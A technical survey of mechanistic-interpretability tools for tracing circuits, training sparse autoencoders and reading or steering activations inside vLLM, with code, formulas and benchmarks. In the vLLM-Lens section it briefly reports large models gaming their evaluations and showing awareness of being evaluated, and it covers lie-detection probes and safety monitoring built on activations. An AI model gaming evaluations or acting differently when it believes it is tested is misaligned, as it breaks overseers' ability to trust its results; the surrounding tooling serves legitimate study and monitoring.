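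Long prompts are difficult because the number of active features grows with the number of tokens, and the table of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of features. *CodeCircuit* (2026) traced Gemma-2-2B on steps of code with at most 8,192 features per graph and 64 targets per batch, and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters. For a whole document, it makes more sense to find the interesting token with a less demanding method and then trace only a short passage around it.

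### Supported models and backends

circuit-tracer needs a transcoder for every MLP in the model, and that limits the choice of models more than the code does. The package page lists these:

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B | yes | yes, in two sizes |
| Llama-3.2, 1B | yes | yes |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | yes | no |
| Gemma-3, 270M to 27B | yes | no |
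| gpt-oss-20b | no | yes |

Llama-3.1-8B isn't on the list, so a researcher would have to supply transcoders for its 32 MLPs or trace another model. They could also trace the model's own MLP units, which requires no transcoders but brings back the problem of units with several meanings. *ADAG* (2026), which builds on a method of this kind, processed 10,000 maths prompts on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in about six hours with four GPUs, or about 8.6 GPU-seconds per prompt.

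The default backend is TransformerLens, and circuit-tracer's model class inherits from its HookedTransformer class. Its developers plan to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version, so a project that uses this backend should pin the versions of both libraries. The NNsight backend works with most Hugging Face models and is required for Gemma-3. According to the package page, the NNsight backend is still experimental, runs slower, uses more memory and may lack some functions.

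`pip install circuit-tracer` installs a package built from a repository under the account name Caerii, not the one linked in Hanna and colleagues' paper, so it's worth checking where an installed copy came from.

### SAELens: storing activations or recomputing them

Training the dictionaries is a separate job, usually done with SAELens for sparse autoencoders. SAELens can train a new autoencoder or download a published one. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lists Matryoshka, JumpReLU and matching-pursuit designs among David Chanin's recent work on SAELens version 6.

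Llama-3.1-8B does have published autoencoders, in a collection called Llama Scope. If `h_louvre` and `h_colosseum` are the residual vectors after layer 16 at the last token, this code finds the ten features that the Louvre prompt activates most strongly relative to the Colosseum prompt:

```python
from sae_lens import SAE

sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="llama_scope_lxr_8x", sae_id="l16r_8x", device="cuda")
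difference = sae.encode(h_louvre) - sae.encode(h_colosseum)
values, features = difference[0].topk(10)
```

Some of these features may have nothing to do with the choice between " Paris" and " Rome". The gradient from attribution patching helps to find the relevant ones. The autoencoder writes the residual vector as $h = \sum_i z_i d_i + b + \varepsilon$, where $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever it failed to reconstruct. Substituting this into the estimate for the whole patch gives

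$$g \cdot (h_{\text{Louvre}} - h_{\text{Colosseum}}) = \sum_i \left(z_i^{\text{Louvre}} - z_i^{\text{Colosseum}}\right)(d_i \cdot g) + g \cdot (\varepsilon_{\text{Louvre}} - \varepsilon_{\text{Colosseum}}) .$$

One gradient is therefore enough to calculate each of the 32,768 features' share of the estimate. If the last term is large, the features miss much of the patch's effect. The linear approximation is least reliable in the residual stream, where this estimate applies, so the top features also need checking with real interventions.

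Training an autoencoder of this size on one layer isn't very demanding for the GPU. The autoencoder has 268 million weights, and storing each one with its gradient and the optimiser's two running averages takes 16 bytes, or 4.3 GB in total. Llama-3.1-8B takes another 16 GB if it has to supply the activations during training.

The main decision is whether to store those activations. At 8 KiB per token, 300 million tokens take 2.5 TB for one layer and 79 TB for all 32. Recomputing the activations up to layer 16 for the same tokens takes about an hour and a half on an H100, if the GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Reading one layer's stored activations from a drive at 3 GB per second takes 14 minutes. Recomputing is usually simpler for a single training run, but storing the activations saves most of a day of GPU time over ten runs with different settings.

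Draye and colleagues compared the two approaches in CLT-Forge, a library for training cross-layer transcoders that can be loaded into circuit-tracer. Reading stored activations was the fastest option, and with enough reuse it saved more time than writing them had taken. Their run on Llama-3.2-1B used 300 million tokens, which produced about 20 TB of activations. Storing these in 8 bits and compressing the files reduced them to around 4 TB, although the paper's best compression ratio of 3.6 would give 5.6 TB. Training then took 17 hours on eight H100s.

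The 8-bit version had a reconstruction error of 12.5%. Yeung's experiments with compressed activations suggest that an error this large may remove some features, so it's sensible to train a small dictionary on both versions before deleting the originals. A later section covers running a finished autoencoder inside a serving engine, which has different overhead.

### CircuitKIT: discovery, evaluation and use in one library

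CircuitKIT covers methods that look for circuits among attention heads, MLPs and their units, without using sparse features. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduces the toolkit because each method tends to come with its own code and file format. CircuitKIT puts 13 discovery algorithms behind one interface and saves their results in one format. It also provides six checks for testing a circuit and seven modules for using it, for example to decide which parts of a model to prune, fine-tune or keep at full precision during quantisation.

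Seth and colleagues ran the six best-tested algorithms on GPT-2 Small with sentences like the John and Mary example. Researchers already know many of the heads the model uses for these sentences. The patching check replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt, and the ablation check sets everything outside it to zero. A score of 1 on either check means the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour.

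| Algorithm | How it works | Time | Patching | Ablation | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | attribution patching on connections | 66 s | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | gradients averaged along a straight path | 87 s | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | gradients averaged along an adaptive path | 140 s | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| ACDC | tests connections one at a time | 3,322 s | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |
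| IBCircuit | trains a mask over components | 63 s | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| CD-T | splits activations during a forward pass | 25 s | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

EAP took a fiftieth of ACDC's time because it estimates all the connections together, while ACDC runs a forward pass for each. ACDC's low scores are less informative because Seth and colleagues forced every algorithm to return a circuit of the same size, which doesn't suit ACDC because it normally chooses the size itself. ACDC also recovered the same target circuit almost perfectly in the full-precision test by Wang and colleagues.

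The three gradient methods all scored 1.00 on patching, but their ablation scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.22. CD-T did well on both checks but found none of the known heads. On the same task in Llama-3.2-1B, EAP-IG scored 1.00 on patching and 0.35 on ablation. If a paper reports only one of these scores, the same circuit could look complete or badly incomplete, depending on which score it reports.

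Researchers can load their own data into CircuitKIT from a spreadsheet by writing templates for the clean and corrupted prompts. Gradient methods subtract activations position by position, so both prompts must have the same number of tokens. By default, CircuitKIT drops pairs of unequal length, so it would drop the landmark pair if "Louvre" and "Colosseum" split into different numbers of tokens. Another setting pads the corrupted prompt with neutral tokens.

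Version 1.0 of circuit-tracer relies on TransformerLens 2.x, so it can't use TransformerBridge until support for version 3 arrives. Until then, a circuit found in a recent model should be compared with Hugging Face's logits, like any other HookedTransformer result. The licence is source-available, not open-source, so companies should read its terms before using the pruning or fine-tuning modules in a product.

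## vLLM-Lens: probes and steering inside a fast inference engine

Probes and steering need only forward passes, so they can run inside an inference engine, where gradient methods can't. Even so, researchers often generated conversations with vLLM, then loaded the same model in Hugging Face Transformers and ran the conversations through it to read the activations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found this slow and inflexible, so it wrote a vLLM plug-in called vLLM-Lens that lets one running model both generate the conversations and provide the activations. Version 1.0.0 came out on 13 March 2026, according to PyPI's *recent updates for vllm-lens* (2026).

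The Institute also wanted to study very large models. Its announcement, *vllm lens*, cites Read and colleagues, who found GLM-5 (about 750 billion parameters) gaming its evaluations and Kimi-K2.5 (about one trillion) showing awareness of being evaluated, but didn't find the same in smaller models. Existing tools couldn't load models this large, couldn't spread them over several machines, or ran too slowly to be useful.

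Besides probes and steering, the plug-in supports activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation that a researcher inserts into their residual stream. The example on the *vllm lens* package page loads the oracle as a LoRA adapter, uses the steering code to insert the activation at a placeholder token, and has the oracle generate up to 50 tokens about it.

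### How a request passes through the plug-in

vLLM loads plug-ins at start-up through an entry point called `general_plugins`. A single installation can then serve several models with different modifications switched on for each, as vLLM (2025) explains. vLLM-Lens registers itself this way and acts at three points:

1. It catches the call to `generate`. The researcher asks for activations or steering in the `extra_args` of the sampling parameters. The plug-in takes these arguments out, attaches PyTorch hooks if the model has none yet, and sends any steering vectors to the worker processes, normally one per GPU.
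2. During each forward pass, the hooks find the rows of the batch that belong to each request and read or steer only those. They move the activations they read to CPU memory and compress them without loss.
3. When a request finishes, the plug-in collects its activations from the workers and adds them to the response. vLLM's scheduler often runs a little past the end of an answer and drops the extra tokens, so the plug-in drops their activations too.

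The second step is the difficult one. Suppose that the Louvre prompt has six tokens, and that vLLM processes it together with one token of somebody's half-finished answer and part of a long document:

| Request | Tokens already computed | Tokens in this pass | Rows in the batch | Positions in the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a half-finished answer | 57 | 1 | 0 | 57 |
| B, the Louvre prompt | 0 | 6 | 1–6 | 0–5 |
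| C, part of a long document | 1,000 | 500 | 7–506 | 1,000–1,499 |

vLLM keeps the boundaries between requests in a tensor called `query_start_loc`, which here contains 0, 1, 7 and 507. A second list, `req_ids`, gives the request for each stretch of rows. If request $i$ starts at row $s_i$, has $n_i$ tokens in this pass and had $c_i$ before it, then its token at position $p$ is in row

$$r = s_i + p - c_i, \qquad \text{provided } 0 \le p - c_i < n_i .$$

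The last token of the Louvre prompt is at position 5, so it is in row 1 + 5 − 0 = 6. In the next pass, request B has only one new token, and if A is still running, that token is in row 1. *Undercurrent* uses the same arithmetic to attach probes to live traffic. It counts a token as generated if its position is at or past the end of the prompt, and it raises an error if the batch contains a request it hasn't registered.

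*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) uses a hand-written hook without this bookkeeping. The hook attaches to layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in vLLM and saves the last row of the batch. That's correct for the example's single short prompt, but in the mixed batch above, it would save row 506, from the middle of the long document.

The hook has another problem, which affects even a single prompt. It takes the first item of the layer's output, but vLLM's Llama layers return the residual stream in two parts, and the first is only the MLP's output. The saved vector has the right shape, so the mistake is easy to miss. *Undercurrent* adds the two parts and stores the sum in a new tensor, because vLLM later overwrites both originals. Its release test compares the result with Transformers on a tiny Llama and allows a relative error of 0.1%. Reading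 only the MLP's output would fail this test, because the error would be about as large as the residual stream itself. *VERS* (2026), which steers a small Qwen model inside vLLM, also works on the sum.

With tensor parallelism, every GPU has a full copy of the residual stream, so vLLM-Lens reads from one GPU and steers on all of them. If four GPUs ran Llama-3.1-8B and only the first one added the steering vector, 8 of the next layer's 32 attention heads would receive the steered stream and the other 24 would receive the original. The mistake would be hard to notice because activations read from the first GPU would still include the vector.

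### Reading whole conversations

vLLM-Lens also plugs into Inspect, the Institute's framework for running evaluations. The announcement includes an example of a lie-detection scorer. After the model has finished a conversation, the scorer sends the whole text back with a limit of one new token and asks for the residual stream at layer 21. It then applies the probe to every token and averages the results. The model still processes the text twice, but the second time is prefill, which handles many tokens in parallel, and the researcher doesn't need a second copy of the model.

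Prefix caching could leave gaps in these readings, because the scorer's request begins with text the engine has just processed. The announcement and the package page don't explain how vLLM-Lens handles this. The safest option is to start the engine with `enable_prefix_caching=False`, or at least to check that there is one vector for each token.

The documented option for reading activations lets users choose layers but not token positions, so responses can get large. For 1,000 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B, one layer takes 8 MB before compression and all 32 take 262 MB. Over HTTP, the plug-in encodes the data as base64 text, which adds a third to its size.

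vLLM has its own system for extracting hidden states, available since version 0.18.0, and its designers decided against putting the data in the response. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, calculates that four layers of an 8,000-token prompt take 268 MB on a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B. The system instead adds a dummy draft model, of the kind that normally guesses upcoming tokens to speed up generation. The dummy does no computation and simply stores the hidden states in its own KV cache, and a connector then writes them to disk. vLLM manages this memory like any other cache, so prefix caching keeps working.

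That makes it good for building a probe's training set, but it can't steer. It saves hidden states only for the prompt, so to get them for a generated answer, the answer must be fed back in as part of a new prompt. It can run on several GPUs, but only within one machine. Schmitt-Ulms notes that the first connector makes the engine wait while it writes.

### The patching experiment

vLLM-Lens has a documented way to add a vector to the residual stream but none to replace the stream. The landmark experiment can still work, because overwriting one vector with another is the same as adding their difference:

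$$h_{\text{Colosseum}} + (h_{\text{Louvre}} - h_{\text{Colosseum}}) = h_{\text{Louvre}} .$$

The script first runs both prompts and reads layer 16. It then runs the Colosseum prompt again and adds the difference at the last token:

```python
from vllm import SamplingParams
from vllm_lens import SteeringVector

read = SamplingParams(
    temperature=0.0, max_tokens=1, logprobs=1000,
    extra_args={"output_residual_stream": [16]})

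# h_louvre, h_colosseum: last-token vectors from two runs with `read`
# last: index of the Colosseum prompt's last token
patch = SamplingParams(
    temperature=0.0, max_tokens=1, logprobs=1000,
    extra_args={"apply_steering_vectors": [SteeringVector(
        activations=h_louvre - h_colosseum,
        layer_indices=[16], position_indices=[last],
        scale=1.0, norm_match=False)]})
```

`norm_match` has to be off so that the difference keeps its original length. vLLM returns log-probabilities instead of logits, but the two differ by the same constant for every token, so the score for " Paris" minus the score for " Rome" is the same either way. By default vLLM returns at most the 20 most likely tokens, and " Paris" may not be among them after the Colosseum prompt. Loading the model with `max_logprobs=1000` raises the limit. The sum won't reproduce the Louvre vector exactly in 16-bit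 numbers, so comparing a few scores with those from the plain hook script is a useful check.

Continuous batching makes a sweep over layers convenient. The first batch reads activations from all 32 layers for both prompts. The second contains 32 copies of the Colosseum prompt, each edited at a different layer with its own vector, and the plug-in applies each edit only to its intended copy.

The method works only if the researcher knows the unpatched activation in advance. Patching layers 5 and 16 in the same run would be awkward because the first patch changes the input to layer 16. The researcher would have to compute the difference for layer 16 from another run with the first patch already in place. Researchers can't patch single heads or MLP outputs without editing the plug-in's source. Conditional steering, where a reading at one layer determines whether later ones are steered, would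 also need new code. Attribution patching is impossible because vLLM has no backward pass.

### The single-GPU benchmark

The Institute timed each tool while OPT-30B, an open model from Meta, generated 1,000 answers to prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of written instructions. Each tool had to return the residual stream of one layer for every token. The announcement gives ratios instead of run times. The last column below is based on reading "20% slower" as 1.2 times the run time.

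| Tool | Run time relative to vLLM-Lens | Run time relative to bare vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM without activations | about 0.8 | 1 |
| vLLM-Lens | 1 | about 1.2 |
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 | about 10 |
| NNsight's vLLM backend, version 0.6.3 | 10.6 | about 13 |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 | about 54 |

vLLM chooses its batch size as it runs. For the tools based on Transformers, the Institute started with batches of 512 prompts and halved the size until the run finished without exhausting GPU memory. This search can miss the best setting by almost a factor of two. If 120 prompts would fit, for example, it stops at 64. NNsight's vLLM backend didn't run out of GPU memory but could run out of CPU memory, so the Institute worked out its batch size by hand.

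Much of the gap between vLLM-Lens and Transformers probably comes from batching and memory management, not from the hooks. Transformers runs each batch until its longest answer is finished, and continuous batching avoids that delay. OPT-30B also makes memory unusually scarce. Its weights take 60 GB in 16 bits, and its key-value (KV) cache takes about 1.4 MB per token, about ten times as much as Llama-3.1-8B's. The gap may therefore be smaller for a newer model with a smaller KV cache.

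The 20% overhead may not carry over to other models either. Python hooks require eager execution, as *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) also notes. Eager execution presumably causes part of the overhead, and it slows small models more than large ones.

The Institute ran the benchmark on Isambard, the cluster on which it had tuned vLLM-Lens, and *vllm lens* acknowledges that this may favour the tool. The benchmark also leaves out NNsight's remote execution. But every request in it asked for the same thing, while vLLM-Lens works best when a batch mixes steered requests, probed requests and requests that only generate text. The Institute therefore expects vLLM-Lens to have a larger advantage in realistic audits.

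The NNsight figure was nearly out of date when the Institute published it, because NNsight's developers were already working on a faster vLLM backend. In a provisional test, that backend matched vLLM-Lens's speed on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four GPUs with tensor parallelism, possibly because NNsight runs the researcher's code on every GPU, while vLLM-Lens copies activations from only one. NNsight had also already dropped, in version 0.5, the intervention graph that the Institute criticized in its announcement as hard to debug.

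Later benchmarks don't show how vLLM-Lens and NNsight compare now. In *Introducing*, Lin (2026) tested interp-engine, another vLLM-based tool, against Transformers. The timings in *Undercurrent* come from GPT-2 on a laptop. NNsight had reached version 0.8.4 by November 2026, so anyone choosing between them on speed should time both on their own model.

### Models too large for one machine

At release, vLLM-Lens was the only tool its developers knew of that supported continuous batching and all four common ways of spreading a model over GPUs. These are tensor parallelism; pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on different GPUs or machines; data parallelism, which runs several copies of the model; and expert parallelism, which applies to mixture-of-experts models. In those models, each layer has many alternative MLPs, and a token passes through only a few of them.

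To test larger models, the Institute ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples from a role-playing dataset, using machines with four H100 GPUs each:

| Model | Parameters | Machines | GPUs used | Time (min:s) | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1 | 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 1 | 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 16 | 3:22 | 54 |
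| GLM-5, FP8 weights | 745 billion | 5 | 20 | 5:43 | 114 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 16 | 4:26 | 71 |

On the three largest models, each machine held a different group of layers and split each layer across its four GPUs. Kimi-K2.5 must have run with quantised weights, because a trillion weights in 16 bits take 2,000 GB and sixteen 80 GB H100s have only 1,280 GB. GLM-5 took longer than Kimi-K2.5 despite having fewer parameters and more GPUs. Total size does not reliably predict the speed of mixture-of-experts models, since each token uses only part of the weights.

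These runs show that a researcher with access to a small cluster can test probes on a trillion-parameter model in under five minutes. They can't be used to compare speed between tools, because no other tool completed the task. NNsight's vLLM backend ran out of memory on several machines with more than about 100 samples, even with small models.

Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more text than 371 samples. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, uses three billion tokens as its example. Reading activations for that many tokens would take about a year at 100 tokens per second, or 28 hours at 30,000 per second. Goodfire also built on an inference engine, but it modified its own copy of SGLang because it judged that SGLang needed less extensive changes than vLLM.

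### Limits and later alternatives

At release, vLLM-Lens could read and steer only the residual stream. The package page for version 1.1.0, released on 14 April 2026, still tells users to edit the source if they want other hooks, and adds that coding agents should manage this easily. The page doesn't mention the Garçon-style interface the developers had planned.

Interp-engine, which Neuronpedia released on 31 August 2026, is less restricted. It also runs on vLLM by default, but researchers can read and change activations at 34 standard points, including some inside attention. Lin reports over 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but a demonstration of one interpretability method on the same model ran only about seven times as fast. Neuronpedia checked interp-engine's outputs on more than 50 models against Transformers and other interpretability tools, and found errors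 in some of those tools. Interp-engine is the more natural choice for patching MLP outputs inside vLLM.

On a Mac, the mlx-lens package can similarly steer and read models in MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework. MLX keeps a model's layers in an ordinary Python list, so the package doesn't need hooks. *Mechanistic interpretability on Apple Silicon* describes how the package temporarily swaps a layer for a wrapper that runs the original layer and adds a steering vector to its output.

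Upgrading vLLM can break any plug-in that reads its internal bookkeeping. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* describes a complete rewrite of the component that prepares each batch, which moves the bookkeeping from the CPU to the GPU. The public interface stays the same, but the rewrite may move the request list that a plug-in relies on. *Undercurrent* guards against this by accepting only vLLM 0.28 and requiring the older runner. With vLLM-Lens, it is also safer to pin the vLLM version and, after any upgrade, to check a few activations against Transformers using a batch of prompts with different lengths.

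## Reading internals without slowing the engine: vLLM Hook, DMI-Lib and OrigaMI

vLLM-Lens keeps most of vLLM's speed, but its Python hooks still require eager execution. Several systems from 2026 avoid this by reading and changing activations in GPU operations that the engine records in its CUDA graphs with the rest of the model. DMI-Lib, from the University of Maryland, copies the activations to the CPU and stores them. OrigaMI, from the Technion in Israel, does its calculations on the GPU and sends back only small results. vLLM Hook, from IBM, can save activations or steer with them.

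### Lost graphs and blocking copies

A Python hook slows an engine in two ways. First, the researcher has to turn off CUDA graphs, because replaying a graph skips Python code. *Language Model Security Modules* measured the effect on Qwen3-4B with a safety probe that reads a single activation. vLLM kept 35 to 49% of its normal throughput with a Python hook, and at least 96% with the reading built into the graph.

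The second is the copy to the CPU. A hook that calls `.cpu()` on an activation makes the CPU wait until the GPU has finished all the work up to that layer and sent the data. Meanwhile the CPU launches nothing new, so the GPU runs out of work. The residual stream of one token takes up only 8 KiB per layer, and the wait takes far longer than the transfer.

Yu and colleagues separated the two effects by timing Qwen3-1.7B in Transformers, first on a prefill step with 64 prompts of 128 tokens and then on a decoding step.

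| How the activations reach the CPU | Extra time, prefill | Extra time, decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers' built-in outputs | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| PyTorch hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |
| DMI-Lib with Python callbacks | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| DMI-Lib with GPU operations | 1.4% | 5.1% |

The built-in outputs barely slow the model's computation, but copying them blocks the work that follows. This delay matters much more in prefill, which produces a lot of data at once, than in decoding. The version with Python callbacks spends little time on copying, and about 95% of its extra decoding time comes from slower computation. PyTorch hooks both slow the computation and block later work during copying.

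LMSYS describes a compromise that keeps part of the graph. In "breakable" CUDA graphs, the engine stops recording at a marked function and resumes after it. At each replay, the function runs as ordinary Python, and the engine copies its result to the fixed address where the next piece of the graph reads it. Prints and assertions work inside a break, and a hook could too. But every break brings back some launch overhead, and a blocking copy inside one still makes the engine wait for the copy to finish.

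Recording the capture in the graph creates a new risk, because a capture that fails to run may leave old values in its buffer. *Language Model Security Modules* describes a system that writes the current step number next to each captured activation and refuses the request if the number is wrong. The system also stops vLLM from reusing a compiled model from an earlier start, which might not contain the capture. For a tool without such checks, a simple test is to run two different prompts and confirm that the saved activations differ.

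### DMI-Lib: from a GPU operator to the CPU

To mark a place for capture, DMI-Lib inserts a small module called a HookPoint, which returns its input unchanged, much like a hook point in TransformerLens. Adding one takes two lines of code in the model. Inside it is a custom PyTorch operator written in CUDA instead of a Python callback, so the engine can record it. Yu and colleagues describe what then happens to a tensor:

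1. As the graph replays, the operator copies the tensor to a reserved part of GPU memory, the payload ring. The operator fills this from beginning to end and then starts again at the beginning, overwriting data that has already left.
2. When the copy is complete, the operator writes a 64-byte record to a second ring, which the CPU can read cheaply. The record gives the tensor's position and length and marks it as ready.
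3. A CPU thread watches the second ring. Once enough tensors are ready, it starts one transfer for all of them, and the model keeps running while the data moves.
4. Other threads move the data on to ordinary memory, add the request ID, token positions and shape, and cut the batch into separate tensors for each request. They can then store the results in ClickHouse, a database.

The operator doesn't have to track which request each row belongs to. vLLM schedules the tokens for each pass before running it, and the HookPoints always run in the same order, so the CPU can prepare a matching list of row labels in advance.

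The vLLM version needs only a few extra settings. This example is adapted from ProjectDMX's *DMI*, the project's code repository:

```python
import os
os.environ["VLLM_DISABLE_COMPILE_CACHE"] = "1"
from vllm import LLM, SamplingParams

options = {"dmx_null_mode": True, "dmx_hook_selection": "vllm-full"}
model = LLM("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B", additional_config=options,
            worker_cls="integration.vllm_adapter.DMXGPUWorker")
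model.generate(["The Louvre is in"], SamplingParams(max_tokens=1))
```

With `dmx_null_mode` on, DMI-Lib captures and transfers activations but discards them afterward, which is useful for timing. To keep them, the researcher turns the mode off and sets up a place to store them.

DMI-Lib can do the first step of the patching experiment, saving the Louvre vector, but not the second, because it can read activations but not change them. The project lists steering and SGLang support as future work. ProjectDMX calls the software a research preview, and it works with Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 models. It can't read attention patterns from FlashAttention either, so users have to switch to eager attention to capture them.

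With tensor parallelism, each GPU has its own rings and saves its own part of each tensor. The researcher joins the parts afterwards using labels in the records, and the GPUs don't have to exchange data for the capture.

### When the link to the CPU is full

The data leaves the GPU over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer. On an H100, PCIe carries at most about 64 GB per second in each direction. If Llama-3.1-8B processes prompts at 25,000 tokens per second, which is roughly what an H100 can sustain, the residual streams of all 32 layers add up to 6.6 GB per second, well within the limit. The attention patterns of 2,048-token prompts would add up to 105 GB per second, 41 GB per second more than PCIe can carry. That excess would fill a 2 GB ring in a twentieth of a second, and a larger ring would only take longer to fill.

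Yu and colleagues tested this case by turning on all 325 HookPoints, including those for attention patterns, and running only prefill. DMI-Lib's overhead was 575 to 726%, depending on ring size, so the work took roughly seven to eight times as long as without capture. PyTorch hooks had an overhead of 807%, so DMI-Lib loses most of its advantage when the link is the bottleneck. With a small set of HookPoints in the same test, DMI-Lib's overhead was 13 to 32%.

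The best remedy is to capture less. HookPoints that the researcher turns off before starting the engine leave no operation in the graph, so they add no overhead. If the remaining HookPoints still produce too much data, DMI-Lib offers two policies. The default keeps everything and makes the model wait when the ring is nearly full. The other skips some requests, either the newest ones in the batch or those that don't match a pattern the researcher chose. Before each pass, the CPU writes a list of which rows to keep, always to the same address, and the operator copies only those rows, so the graph doesn't change. Skipping requests reduced the overhead in one overload test from 692% to 56%.

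Skipping requests is acceptable for monitoring, but it can bias a dataset used to train probes. The system skips them only when it is busy, so the saved activations may underrepresent long prompts or large batches.

A slow probe on the CPU leads to the same choice even if the link is fast enough. *Undercurrent* has one setting that drops activations when a probe falls behind and another that slows down generation. In a test on GPT-2, the probe took about twice as long per activation as the model took per token. When activations were dropped, the probe missed about half of the 1,008, but the model ran at normal speed. When generation was slowed instead, the probe received all of them and throughput fell by 53%.

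### How much DMI-Lib slows the model

The main offline test used 500 requests from each of two sets of real chatbot conversations, three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and an H100. Every tool ran on Transformers and moved the activations to CPU memory. In the harder version, each tool captured seven tensors per layer, or 224 in total for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Tool | Overhead | Average |
|---|---|---|
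| DMI-Lib | 0.4–6.8% | 3.6% |
| PyTorch hooks | 34.0–59.8% | 46.9% |
| NNsight | 54.1–71.2% | 62.3% |

The project's chart of these results shows throughput relative to plain Transformers, so the percentages probably measure lost throughput. If so, NNsight's 71% means the run took about three and a half times as long as with plain Transformers.

An overhead of this size for NNsight is plausible, because NDIF's own estimate is that each access to an activation adds 0.03 to 0.2 milliseconds. At that rate, 224 accesses add 7 to 45 milliseconds to a pass that takes about 33. Capturing only one hidden state per layer, the final normalisation and the logits reduced the overhead to 21–57% for NNsight and 1–3% for DMI-Lib.

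DMI-Lib's ring also takes up GPU memory. A 2 GB ring reduced the largest batch that fitted on an 80 GB GPU with a compiled Qwen3-14B from 124 to 116. Writing the activations to a database on disk made one run 4.9% longer than capturing them without storing them.

Yu and colleagues then tested DMI-Lib in vLLM with requests arriving at random times. At up to 16 requests per second, it added less than 10% to the time per output token. For Llama-3.1-8B, that time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

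The developers made these measurements themselves, and in every comparison between rival tools in this section, the winning system's developers ran the test. They chose the models, the number of hooks and the settings of the other tools, and they knew their own software best.

### OrigaMI: reads, writes and conditions

DMI-Lib suits work where the researcher wants to keep the activations. Many probes and steering methods don't need that. A probe turns 4,096 numbers into one score, and steering uses an activation only within the same pass. OrigaMI is designed for such methods. Blum and colleagues call each one an "app", and they used their survey of published methods to design a small language in which a researcher describes an app by four properties:

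- whether it reads, writes, or writes only under a condition
- what the condition is, if there is one
- which part of the layer it acts on, such as the output of the MLP
- which layers it acts on

The conditional refusal method from the earlier sections looks like this:

```python
steer = SteerLogic(refusal)
similar = CosSim(direction, 0.5)
app = (m.write(steer.run)
        .layer[15:23]
        .submodule("mlp.post")
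        .cond(similar.layer([12])
                     .submodule("mlp.post")))
```

The slice includes layer 23, unlike an ordinary Python slice. `SteerLogic` and `CosSim` come from a library of 15 GPU programs. OrigaMI's compiler inserts calls to these programs into the model before vLLM records its graphs. The compiler rejects an app whose condition isn't available before the first write.

In NNsight, the same method uses an ordinary `if`, so the CPU has to wait for the result of the comparison. OrigaMI leaves the result on the GPU. At layer 12, `CosSim` writes a yes or no for each token to a small buffer, and at layers 15 to 23, `SteerLogic` reads the buffer to determine which tokens to steer. The graph contains the same operations whatever the results.

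Different requests in a batch can use different apps. At each step, OrigaMI fills in a table with one bit for each pair of request and app, and every app checks the table to find which requests use it. An operator can also turn an app off completely, which leaves its operations in the recorded graph but stops them from running. This takes microseconds, whereas restarting vLLM to remove an app took 28 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B.

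The language is less flexible than Python. A new calculation requires a new GPU program, and someone has to mark the places where apps can attach in each new model architecture. The surveyed methods don't include patching between prompts, so the landmark experiment would probably need custom code. Running it with plain hooks would be quicker.

### FlashInspect: exporting only the large attention weights

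FlashAttention never stores the attention pattern, but methods that use the pattern often need only its largest weights. FlashInspect, OrigaMI's modified version of FlashAttention, exports the weights above a threshold $\tau$ that the researcher chooses.

The difficulty is that the kernel doesn't know a weight's final value until it has gone through all the keys. If $s_c$ is the score of key $c$, its share after the first $t$ keys is

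$$a_c^{(t)} = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_t}} .$$

Each later key adds a positive number to the denominator, so the share can only fall. If a key's share is already below $\tau$ when the kernel reaches it, its final weight must be below $\tau$ too, so the kernel can discard it. The kernel keeps the other keys as candidates, and a second kernel checks them against the final sum.

Here is how it works for five keys and a threshold of 0.2. For simplicity, the kernel takes the keys one at a time instead of in blocks.

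| Key | $e^{s}$ | Share on arrival | Candidate | Final weight | Exported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 | yes | 0.10 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | yes | 0.05 | no |
| 3 | 11 | 11/14 = 0.79 | yes | 0.55 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 1/15 = 0.07 | no | 0.05 | no |
| 5 | 5 | 5/20 = 0.25 | yes | 0.25 | yes |

The weights for one query add up to 1, so at most $1/\tau$ of them can reach the threshold. With $\tau = 0.01$, the kernel exports at most 100 weights per query in each head, however long the prompt is. The full pattern grows with the prompt, from 2,048 weights per query at 2,048 tokens to 16,384 at 16,384 tokens.

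The candidates need more room because early keys nearly always pass the first check. Blum and colleagues reserve space for 16 times as many candidates as the maximum number of exported weights. At $\tau = 0.01$ that's 1,600 places per query, almost as many as a full row has for a 2,048-token prompt, so the method saves much more memory on long prompts. If the candidates don't fit, FlashInspect marks the result as incomplete, but this never happened in their tests.

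With Llama-3.1-8B and 16,000-token prompts, FlashInspect increased the mean time between tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recomputing the scores. FlashInspect can't yet select weights by position. Methods that use small weights, for instance to measure how evenly a head spreads its attention, still need the whole pattern.

### What OrigaMI's apps cost

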